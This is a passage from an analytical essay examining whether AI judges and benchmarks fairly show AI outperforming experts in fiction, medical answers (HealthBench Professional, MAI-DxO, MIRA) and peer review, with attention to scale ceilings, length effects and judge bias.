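A ceiling can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that on a scale with no upper limit, three experts' essays deserve 4, 6 and 9, and three AI essays deserve 6 each. The experts average 6.3 and the AI system 6. If the scale stops at 5, the experts' marks become 4, 5 and 5, and they average 4.7 to the AI system's 5. The cap removes the advantage the experts gained from their outstanding essay, but their weak essay still lowers their average, which helps whichever side is more consistent.

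Something like this may have happened with creativity. The human stories averaged 4.90, so if the judge gave each one a single whole-number mark, at least 90 of the 100 also got a 5. The difference between the groups would then come from ten human stories or fewer. That would be evidence that the AI produced fewer weak stories, but no evidence about whether its best stories were better than the best human ones, and Premise 5 concerns that upper range.

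Pairwise comparison removes the ceiling because the judge must pick one text even if it would give both full marks. But when the judge detects no difference in quality, its choice may depend on length or familiar wording.

Even among the human stories, where the marks did vary, the AI judge's rankings agreed only weakly with people's. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of story pairs that two judges rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration, which means that the AI judge and people ranked about 65% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The value for creativity was 0.23. For surprise it was 0.01, which is no better than chance. The AI judge's creativity marks were most closely related to its marks for elaboration and unrelated to its marks for surprise, whereas people's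 were related to novelty, originality and surprise.

### Judges trained on experts' choices

Defenders of AI judges can reply that these were general-purpose models, and that a judge trained on experts' decisions would do better. There is something for it to learn, since the experts in the imitation study agreed with one another far more than ordinary readers did. A common design gives each text a score *r* and adjusts the scores to fit the choices that experts have actually made:

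P(expert prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp[−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)])

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. The scores have no upper limit, so the design avoids the ceiling. But they are extrapolations for texts better than any in the training data.

Mirowski and colleagues tested whether an evaluator tuned to experts' preferences could improve the stories that Fabula helps to write. The more advanced versions of the app generate several candidates for a scene or plot outline. A language model acting as an expert editor then lists each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the app keeps the one the model rates highest. The team reports that, by its own evaluations, this search produces significantly better stories, though users wait longer for them. That is encouraging for a writing tool, where a person reads the result and can reject it, but it is weaker evidence that AI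 surpasses experts, particularly if an automated evaluator helped measure the improvement as well as select the candidates.

The imitation study shows how such a judge could go wrong. A judge that could only spot machine text, and always picked the human excerpt, would agree with the expert majority on 124 of the 150 prompted pairs (83%) but only 34 of the 90 fine-tuned pairs (38%). A judge trained on the prompted pairs could easily learn this shortcut, and its high accuracy would be mistaken for literary judgment until the AI's writing changed. The remedy is to keep collecting experts' verdicts on work by the newest models and to report the judge's accuracy on those pairs separately.

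It also matters which experts supply the training data. Some writers who worked with Mirowski and colleagues objected to the idea that one story structure suits every culture, and the paper contrasts the Western dramatic arc with *kishōtenketsu*, a four-part form common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean storytelling. Tastes also change within one tradition. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who observed that American writing programmes taught "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and "Find your voice" from the 1960s on. An AI judge trained on one generation's verdicts would have penalised some of the writing that the next generation admired.

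### What a short excerpt leaves out

Nearly all this evidence comes from very short texts. A 450-word excerpt is about half a percent of an 80,000-word novel. In the imitation study, the writers and models also received a summary of the events, so they didn't have to invent a plot or decide what a scene was for. The experiment tested how well they could turn material they were given into sentences.

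Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the length of the excerpts on the ground that any longer work has to sustain the same voice and quality, and that novelists also build books from smaller pieces. This is reasonable in that a good novelist must be able to write a good page, but that ability isn't enough to produce a good novel. A novelist may write a flat early scene because a later one depends on it, and a judge who sees only the flat scene will prefer something livelier. Chakrabarty and colleagues themselves say that the models of the time could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words without human help. Current models work on far longer tasks, but an experiment on excerpts cannot show whether they can keep a novel's plot coherent, let alone do the rest of what a novel requires.

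Pairwise comparisons also hide repetition between works. Suppose an AI system writes a hundred stories, each slightly better than the human story it is paired with, but sixty end with the same bedside reconciliation. A judge who sees one pair at a time would not notice the repetition. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite earlier research in which the use of generative AI made creative work less diverse as a whole, and Fabula's designers had their system list well-known stories to avoid before planning a new one. Experimenters could test for repetition by giving experts twenty stories from each source and asking which collection they would rather publish. An AI judge could also take this test, provided it compared the collections as wholes.

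For the fine-tuned models, originality is doubtful for another reason. They learned the style that the experts admired from the collected works of the writers who invented it, such as Marilynne Robinson and Han Kang. The models did not copy the passages they were imitating, since their excerpts shared little wording with them. Writing well in a borrowed voice is a real skill, which young writers also practise, but it doesn't show that a model could have invented the voice.

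Ratings given straight after reading also don't show which work will last. Some ordinary readers judged a text worse because they had to read it twice, while literary critics often value books that reward a second reading. Hume's test of time takes centuries, but in a shorter version the same experts could judge the same pairs again after six months and say which excerpts they remembered. At the study's rate of $75 for ten comparisons, repeating the quality judgments for all 240 pairs with three experts each would cost about $5,400.

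## Medical answers: physicians and AI judges compared

Unlike fiction, a medical answer can be partly checked against facts. A scan or an operation, for example, can usually show whether a patient with abdominal pain has appendicitis. Other parts of a medical answer are as much a matter of taste as an essay is. When replying to a worried patient, good doctors disagree about whether to list five rare causes or only the likely one, how strongly to urge a hospital visit, and how blunt to be. The claim that "AI surpasses physicians" can refer to either kind of quality, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

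### Diagnoses

AI's clearest wins are in diagnosis. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model acts as a panel of physicians. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

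A judge's preference for AI-written prose is unlikely to explain these gaps, because each case had a known diagnosis. Premise 1, that the human baseline is fair, still matters, because a generalist who saw one of the journal's cases in practice would probably call a specialist. The physicians did better on the ordinary cases than on the journal's, while the system did about the same, so its lead shrank from 47 points to 33.

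Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, found that AI had a smaller lead over board-certified physicians. Their system, MIRA, works inside a simulated hospital record, where it questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The patient is another language model, which answers from the notes of a real case. The team compared MIRA's diagnoses with those in the hospital's records. On 311 cases covering eight diseases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time and four board-certified physicians 78.1%. A second group, mostly doctors still in training, scored 71.1%. MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians was wide for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%) and marginal for pulmonary embolism.

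Hospital records are a poorer standard for judging treatment. MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests in the records and the certified physicians ordered 28%, so MIRA came closer to what the hospital did. But a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis with fewer tests may have practised better medicine, and the records can't show which tests the patient needed.

Even when the correct diagnosis is known, measured accuracy depends on how answers are scored. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of *NEJM* cases that typically run to about 1,080 words. The correct disease was among GPT-5's ten suggestions in 42% of cases, but was its top suggestion in only 12%. A report of diagnostic accuracy therefore means little unless it states how many guesses the physicians and the AI were each allowed.

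### HealthBench Professional

Most questions that clinicians ask a chatbot have no recorded diagnosis to compare the answer with. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests AI systems on 525 conversations about patient care, medical writing and research. Physicians wrote the conversations and a list of criteria for each one, with positive points for things a good reply should do and negative points for errors. The AI system writes the next reply, and an AI judge decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

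For example, a nurse might ask about the dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys. Under the criteria, a reply might earn 10 points for giving the correct reduced dose, 6 for asking for the latest kidney test and 4 for mentioning the main drug interaction, and lose 8 for recommending the standard dose. A reply that gives the reduced dose and mentions the interaction but does not ask for the test earns 14 of 20 points, or 70%.

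In this kind of rubric grading, people set the criteria and the AI judge only applies them. That is an advantage over asking a model which answer is better, where the model also has to choose the criteria.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Without the clinical product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, so about 11 points of the 15-point lead came with the product. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and Grok 4.20 scored 36.1, so the result is mainly about one product rather than AI systems in general.

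A reply can be safe and accurate and still score low on the benchmark because it lacks several things on the list. Before the launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, yet the same product scored only 59.0. The physicians' score of 43.7 therefore doesn't mean that they were wrong more than half the time. Their replies left out much of what the doctors who wrote the criteria wanted to see. Some of those omissions were presumably lapses. Others may reflect disagreement about what belongs in a reply, and a model that has learned from thousands of physicians' ratings would then have an advantage that owes little to medical skill.

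The format may also have held the physicians back. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI had raised this limitation of the original HealthBench, since doctors do not normally write chat-style responses. An early result from that test supports this explanation. In September 2024, physicians could improve a model's replies by editing them, but those who wrote their own replies scored lowest of all. Physicians evidently knew things the model had missed, but did not produce this kind of text unaided. By April 2025, the newest models outscored physicians without such editing.

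OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The judge was GPT-5.4, which also runs inside the winning product. This is a concern because Ansari and colleagues found that models tend to rank their own medical answers higher than other models do. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for this bias than rankings do, and GPT-5.4 gave itself only 1.1 points more than it gave Claude, so it seems unlikely that it favored its own text by much unless Claude's replies were much better. Because both sets of replies were machine-written, comparing them doesn't test whether the judge favors machine text in general.

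The choice of cases, on the other hand, probably worked against the AI systems. About a third of the conversations came from "red teaming", in which doctors deliberately looked for the models' weak points, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Suppose hard conversations make up 10% of the original pool and 35% of the test, and an AI system scores 40 on them and 70 on the rest. It would average 67 on the pool but 59.5 on the test. Physicians find different things difficult, so they might score 44 on both kinds. The AI system would then lead by 23 points on the pool but 15.5 on the test. If the real selection worked like this, the published lead understates the lead on ordinary questions.

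### The charge for length

Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, because each extra sentence is another chance to mention something on the list. HealthBench Professional therefore comes with a length adjustment:

*s*ₐ = *s* − 0.0000294(ℓ − 2000)

Here *s* is the reply's score as a fraction between 0 and 1, ℓ is its length in characters, and *s*ₐ is the adjusted score. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score. A reply of 4,400 characters loses 0.0000294 × 2,400 = 0.071, or about 7 points out of 100, so a raw score of 65 becomes 58. A reply of 800 characters gains about 3.5 points.

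The Decoder does not say whether the scores of 59.0 and 43.7 include this adjustment. If they don't, length is unlikely to explain the whole 15.3-point lead, because at this rate the AI replies would have to average some 5,200 characters (more than 800 words) longer than the physicians'. Length could explain the 4.4-point lead of GPT-5.4 on its own, since a difference of 1,500 characters, or about 250 words, would cancel it.

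The length adjustment deducts as much for a paragraph of warning signs as for a paragraph of padding. This is defensible, because the criteria already reward the warning signs, but the penalty is small. An extra sentence of 100 characters loses 0.3 points, while meeting a criterion worth a twentieth of the total earns 5, so adding the sentence raises the expected score if it has more than a 6% chance of meeting such a criterion. A system optimized for a high score would therefore mention every remotely relevant point, provided that it avoided the errors on the negative list. A busy doctor might prefer a reply that mentioned only the two most important points.

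### OpenAI's physician panel

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a comparison judged by physicians instead of an AI. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and web access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians rated 3,500 responses, from these physicians and several models, for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on these criteria. It also found that the model was less likely than the physicians to miss a warning sign, ignore the local healthcare system or fail to ask for information it needed.

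A bias found only in AI judges can't explain this result, so the HealthBench lead is less likely to be just an artefact of the judge. However, OpenAI ran both comparisons, so they are not independent, and they also tested different models.

The text of the announcement does not state how many physicians were on the panel, whether they knew which replies came from a model, how often they agreed, or how long the replies were. These details matter because the chatbot's lead in the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues shrank when the physicians' answers were longer, and blinding failed in the Hannover Medical School study. If OpenAI's panel compared 400-word replies with 80-word ones, its verdict would partly reflect how thoroughly the replies were written.

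OpenAI had also, in a sense, trained the model for this test. It works with more than 260 physicians who review example responses and describe ideal ones, and it uses their feedback to shape how ChatGPT answers. The physicians who wrote the competing replies presumably had no similar feedback on what a panel of colleagues would favour. The model's advantage would be greater if the panel came from the same network. Physician approval is a sensible goal, so none of this is improper. But neither the panel nor the criteria measured whether patients got better.

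### AI judges against specialists

The largest direct comparison between AI judges and specialists comes from Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and had four AI systems answer them: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Then 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. They judged accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general models also judged the same pairs on the same criteria.

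The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best, but disagreed about how to rank the other three systems. Averaged over the five criteria, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between each judge and the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Pooling the three judges, which come from different companies, gave −0.067, so the panel agreed with the specialists less than Gemini or Claude did alone.

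Those correlations rest on only 30 comparisons, since four systems make six pairs and there are five criteria. Assuming no ties, a τ of −0.20 means that GPT-5.5 ordered 12 pairs as the specialists did and 18 the opposite way, while Gemini ordered 22 as the specialists did. Random rankings would produce an average τ at least as far from zero as −0.20 nearly half the time. The figure is therefore better evidence of no visible relation between GPT-5.5's ranking and the specialists' than of a reversed ranking.

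Self-preference explains only part of the disagreement. The specialists ranked GPT-5.5's answers last on every criterion. If GPT-5.5 had moved its own answers from last to first each time and otherwise copied the specialists' order, three of the six pairs would have changed and τ would have been 0. A τ below 0 means it must also have disagreed with the specialists about the order of the other systems. It was not simply rewarding length, because its own answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

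The specialists are not a perfect standard either. They spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, and they rated each system more favorably on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. Two specialists who judged the same pair were within one step of each other on a five-step scale about three quarters of the time, which is modest agreement by such a loose measure. After correction for chance, their agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on ease of checking. GPT-5.5 may have been right about some of its brief answers.

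OpenEvidence also recruited and paid the raters, and about half of them had accounts with it. However, the researchers had no affiliation with the company, and its lead in accuracy persisted among raters without accounts. The study shows that an AI judge can rank AI answers quite differently from specialists. Because it included no answers written by people, it cannot show whether the judge would favour an AI answer over a doctor's.

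### Agreement varies by task

Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that physicians in seven studies had given to responses by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then had AI judges score the same responses using the same rubrics. An AI judge counted as agreeing with a physician if their scores were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within a tenth of the scale on the other rubrics. The table gives the best result among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

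| Work scored | Physicians agreeing with each other | Best AI judge agreeing with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses in hard published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnoses in emergency cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Quality of consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The table favors the AI judges in two ways. First, it shows the best of three judges for each task, selected after the results were known. An experimenter who chose one in advance could do much worse. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Second, where several physicians had marked a response, the AI judges' scores were compared with the physicians' reconciled or average score, which is less noisy than one colleague's opinion and so easier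 to match.

The AI judges did not consistently do better on cases with a known diagnosis than on work that needs judgment. They fell furthest short of the physicians on managing patients, which needs judgment, but the best AI judge did better on consultation notes than on the hard diagnoses, relative to the physicians. No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave the hard diagnoses an average of 71%, compared with the physicians' 88%, but scored the emergency cases slightly higher than the physicians did.

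The team trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. The resulting judge, PrecepTron, matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored responses from two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Including five scored examples in the untrained model's prompt worked less reliably and made it worse at judging consultation notes. It seems that a rubric leaves out much of what physicians mean by it, and that a judge can learn some of this from their scores.

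### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when an AI judge and a clinician agree, they may have noticed different things. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could tell when a reply to a patient left out something important. On one set of 540 replies marked by clinicians, the judges had a 49% to 56% chance of scoring a complete reply higher than an incomplete one, compared with 50% for guessing. On a larger set from the original HealthBench, the chance was 50% to 66%.

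When the AI judge and the clinician both marked a reply as incomplete, they identified the same omission only 24.6% of the time. In another 30.2% of cases, their reasons did not overlap at all. One reply gave a pregnant woman advice about lifting weights. The clinician marked it as incomplete because it did not warn her against weights that could drop on her abdomen, while the AI judge did so because it did not say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both concerns are reasonable, but a developer who revised the reply to fix the omissions identified by the AI judge would have left out the warning the clinician wanted.

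The judges were small or fairly old models (Llama 3.3 70B, a medical model based on Llama, and GPT-5 Mini), so current ones may do better. AI systems also did some of the checking. GPT-5 Mini decided whether two reasons matched, and GPT-4.1 decided which HealthBench replies counted as complete. The weak results on the 540 replies don't depend on GPT-4.1, because clinicians marked those replies directly.

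HealthBench Professional avoids much of this problem because its judge does not have to work out what is missing. When DeLucia and colleagues gave their judges the clinicians' own criteria for the HealthBench replies, the figure rose to between 85% and 93%. They rightly set that result aside because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the reference labels, so the result mostly shows that AI judges agree with one another about how to apply the criteria.

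*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and machine-written German hospital discharge summaries. The AI judges were six models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Replacing the expert panel with these judges changed 41.7% of the winners. Pairwise comparison was the judges' weakest format, whereas it worked far better than rubrics for the legal drafts in *JudgmentBench*.

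When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the AI judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices, and every judge switched to the machine-written summary more often than to the human one. The researchers interpret this as a bias toward machine text, but the reversals measure position bias and can't show that on their own. The share of experts' verdicts that the AI judges overturned is more useful, though these judges were smaller than the leading commercial models.

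### Errors that favour one side

A judge can disagree with physicians often and still compare AI systems and doctors fairly. What matters is whether its errors fall equally on both sides:

measured lead = true lead + (*e*ₐ − *e*ₚ)

Here *e*ₐ and *e*ₚ are the average amounts by which the judge overrates the AI system's answers and the physicians' answers. On the 19-point rubric, GPT-5's marks were on average 15 percentage points below the marks physicians gave. If GPT-5 marked both groups' answers 15 points too low, the AI system's lead would not change. If it marked AI answers 5 points too low and physicians' answers 20 points too low, it would add 15 points to the AI system's lead, which is about the size of the lead on HealthBench Professional.

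Studies differ on whether AI judges favour AI answers. In *The Unreliable Judges*, AI judges strongly favoured AI answers to clinical questions. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for GPT-5, Claude or Gemini to favour its own answers on the four tasks where they could test for one. To check whether PrecepTron had learned to reward AI style, they also retrained it for the 19-point rubric without AI-written responses, and found no sign that it had.

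PrecepTron also reproduced the main results of five earlier studies, including the finding that GPT-4 did as well as or better than physicians who used conventional resources. This is good evidence that an AI judge can compare people and machines reliably, but it is not independent evidence that GPT-4 was better. PrecepTron learned from the same physicians who marked the original studies, so any preference they had for GPT-4's style would also affect its scores.

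The MIRA study provides some narrower evidence to the contrary. An AI judge and a physician both checked whether the simulated patient answered consistently in 622 question-and-answer pairs, some from MIRA's conversations and some from the physicians'. The two agreed on between 98.6% and 99.5% of the checks, depending on what they were checking, so they disagreed on at most about nine. Even if all nine concerned MIRA's 300 pairs and shifted its result in the same direction, the change would have been only three percentage points, so any bias toward either source would have been small. However, the task was easy, since the judge only had to compare short replies with each other or with a written history. A judge that is unbiased about facts it can look up may still overrate a fluent AI reply for completeness or tone.

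On HealthBench Professional, ChatGPT for Clinicians would still lead if the AI judge had a bias of 5 or even 10 points toward AI replies, but GPT-5.4 alone, with its 4.4-point lead, might not. Physicians could measure this bias by marking a sample of AI and physician replies against the same criteria, without knowing who wrote them, and comparing the AI judge's errors on the two sets. OpenAI could arrange this, since physicians have already reviewed more than 700,000 of its models' responses.

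## Peer review and legal teaching: experts who preferred the AI's work

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's unpublished paper, suggest improvements and usually advise a journal on whether to publish it. There is no answer key for grading reviews, and reviewers of the same paper often disagree. In October 2026, King and Worthington claimed in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI now writes better reviews than well-paid human experts. Their main evidence is an AI judge's verdict, which they tested in several ways, including by asking people.

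### A well-paid human baseline

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university researchers feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. Specialists choose reviewers from other institutions, who are well paid to read the whole anonymised paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. King and Worthington used all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026. Ten of them had two reviews, for a total of 134. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review high or very high.

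This is a much stronger baseline than volunteers' replies on Reddit, but it is still one expert at a time, whereas a journal usually combines reports from two or three.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the anonymised paper and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, but had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it received a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and left the judging criteria out of it.

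The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so no model assessed a review from its own company. It first decided, from the paper alone, which of seven topics applied (the topic of figures, for instance, did not apply to a paper without any). It then compared the two reviews overall and on each applicable topic, and scored each review from 0 to 10. It read every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times.

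Claude's review won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the verdict changed with the order of the reviews, so the human review never won. EconoTimes noticed that one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134, and that the paper does not explain the difference. The AI's reviews also did better on every topic.

### Style, length and false claims

If the 134 pairs are a fair sample, the exact 95% interval for how often GPT-5.5 would prefer Claude's review has a lower bound of about 94.7%. This is very strong evidence for premise 2, that the judge prefers the AI's work. King and Worthington's further tests address the other premises.

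Because Laurito and colleagues had found that AI models tend to prefer machine-written text, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) repeated the comparison with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The paper reports that the AI kept its advantage, both in this test and among reviews of similar length. This is good evidence that wording and length did not produce the result on their own. The judge may still have favored the kind of criticism that AI models make, which rewriting does not change.

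GPT-5.5 had made its overall choice without seeing the paper, so it could not tell a sound criticism from a confident misreading. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when GPT-5.5 also received the full manuscript in a later check, it still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 pairs.

A separate audit checked individual claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. It found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (15.9%). The AI's reviews in this audit came from the matched condition, so web searches cannot explain the difference.

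The audit is probably the most persuasive of the tests because it depends less on taste. But it counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, and claims that the manuscript could not settle stayed in the total as if they were sound. It therefore measures how carefully the reviewer read the paper. One reviewer might correctly point out that a table has 14 rows when the text mentions 15, while another warns that the field abandoned the paper's main method five years ago. The audit can check the first claim against the manuscript but not the second, even though the second would matter far more to the authors.

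### Thirty judgments on ten pairs

Three former editors of leading journals read ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI's review in 26 of their 30 judgments. Since these are the study's only comparisons judged by people, they are the main evidence for premise 4, that the judge's preferences track quality as the field understands it.

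Ten pairs cannot carry much. Suppose that the editors had preferred the AI's review in all ten. If the AI's true win rate with such editors is *p*, the chance of ten wins in a row is *p*¹⁰. The exact 95% interval leaves out any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 2.5%, so its lower end is where

*p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.69.

Even a perfect result would thus have been compatible with human reviewers winning almost a third of the time.

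Four of the 30 judgments did not favor the AI. Treating the judgments as 30 separate tests gives an interval from 69% to 96%, but they are not separate, because the three editors read the same ten pairs. An unusually weak human review could lose three votes for the same reason. By majority vote, the AI won between eight and ten pairs, depending on how the four dissenting votes were distributed. The lower bound is 69% with ten wins, about 55% with nine, and 44% with eight, which would not exclude a small human advantage.

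The editors' 26 to 4 vote still makes it likely that similar editors would choose the AI's review in a clear majority of cases. But the near-total win comes from GPT-5.5 alone. King and Worthington could have learned more from the same amount of work by giving each editor a different ten pairs, since the 30 judgments would then have covered 30 pairs, more than a fifth of the collection.

The editors had also not read the papers. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that without a close reading they could not properly assess a review's scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Journal editors routinely weigh reviews of papers outside their specialty, so their preference is some evidence of a review's quality. It is weaker evidence when one review makes twelve plausible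 points and the other makes five, because an editor would need to read the paper to judge the value of each point.

Erz credits King and Worthington with many careful checks but also relays a complaint that nearly all the papers were quantitative. King and Worthington say the collection includes purely qualitative work and formal mathematics, but they accept that they would need more evidence to extend the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclose their role in creating and running the service, though a finding that AI writes better reviews does little to promote it.

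The study did not measure whether the AI's reviews improved the papers, which is the outcome that matters most for a service meant to improve drafts. The service could test this directly by sending half its authors an AI review and half a human one, then having specialists compare the revised papers blind. Turner also notes that the results don't show whether AI reviews would help an editor decide what to publish, which is the other job of peer review.

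### Scientists rate the criticisms one by one

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) avoided the problem of judges who don't know the paper under review. Forty-five scientists, each matched to papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews, and the AI ones from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could open the papers' supplementary files and code.

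The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those rated above 0, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Fully positive |
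|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human reviewer was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. GPT-5.2 was wrong more often, but its correct points were more often important.

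The same scientists rated GPT-5.2 less favorably when they judged whole reviews. They thought the top-rated human's review was better on slightly more than half of the papers, and that GPT-5.2's was as good or better on 48.6%. The two results are consistent because the top-rated humans made more criticisms. The AI reviewers could make at most five per paper, while the humans had no limit. Criticisms from top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and those from GPT-5.2 received 259, with some criticisms counted twice because they had two raters. An author who received the best human review typically got about twice as many useful points, along with more useless ones.

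Kim and colleagues regard the five-point limit as a handicap for the AI, but it could also have helped, since a reviewer limited to five points can leave out its weakest ones. On a benchmark the team built later, raising the limit to fifteen did not lower the share of GPT-5.4's criticisms that passed. This is evidence against such an advantage, although an AI marked the criticisms on that benchmark.

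The scientists knew which reviews came from AI systems, because the survey asked them which AI reviewers matched the human ones. If they marked down machine work, as readers did with labelled passages of Queneau, the models deserved somewhat higher ratings. But the papers were published with their official reviews between 2020 and 2025, so the models may have been trained on some of this material, which could have raised their ratings even though the team blocked the publishers' websites during the test.

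### What a specialist notices

The scientists' written comments describe 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was not knowing a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a CERN particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed the detail was missing, but explained that such collaborations keep it internally and nobody expects authors to release it. The second most common weakness was being harsh about minor matters or making demands beyond the paper's scope.

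Another 37 comments described an AI reviewer saying that something was missing from a paper when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the study included an equation and several lines on that correction.

A judge with the manuscript could catch the second kind of error by finding the equation. The CERN error is harder to catch, because nothing in the manuscript contradicts the criticism. GPT-5.5 might make the same mistake about the field's customs, and a former editor of a political science journal would have no reason to doubt the complaint. The error would also have passed the audit of claims. If Claude's rapidPeer reviews contained errors like this, most of King and Worthington's tests would have missed them.

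Specialists also valued that the AI reviewers checked statistical assumptions and read submitted code. One scientist admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long. About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 82% of those were correct.

The two studies seem to disagree about accuracy. King and Worthington found about a third as many errors in the AI's reviews as in the human ones, while Kim and colleagues found all three models less accurate than the best human reviewer of each paper. Part of the difference comes from comparing the models with the best reviewer, since they were at least as accurate as the worst one. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models Kim and colleagues tested, and those models often had to keep track of supplementary files and code as well as the paper. The standards for accuracy also differed, since a specialist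 could reject a criticism for reasons that weren't in the manuscript.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same point. When they paired one criticism from each of two AI reviewers, the criticisms matched in 21% of cases, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. (GPT-5.4 did the matching, and the team corrected its counts using 164 pairs that people had labelled.) The AI reviewers came from three companies, so choosing a judge from a different company does not ensure different opinions. When GPT-5.5 read Claude's review, it probably found many of the criticisms it would have made itself. It may have judged the human reviewer's points less important because they were unfamiliar, even after the rewriting gave both reviews the same style. This overlap is the best evidence from peer review for Li's general objection that AI systems think alike.

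King and Worthington could test for this by first having GPT-5.5 write its own review of each paper. If GPT-5.5 then favored Claude's review most strongly on the papers where both models had made the same points, that agreement would be a likely cause of its preference.

### Comparisons with other judges

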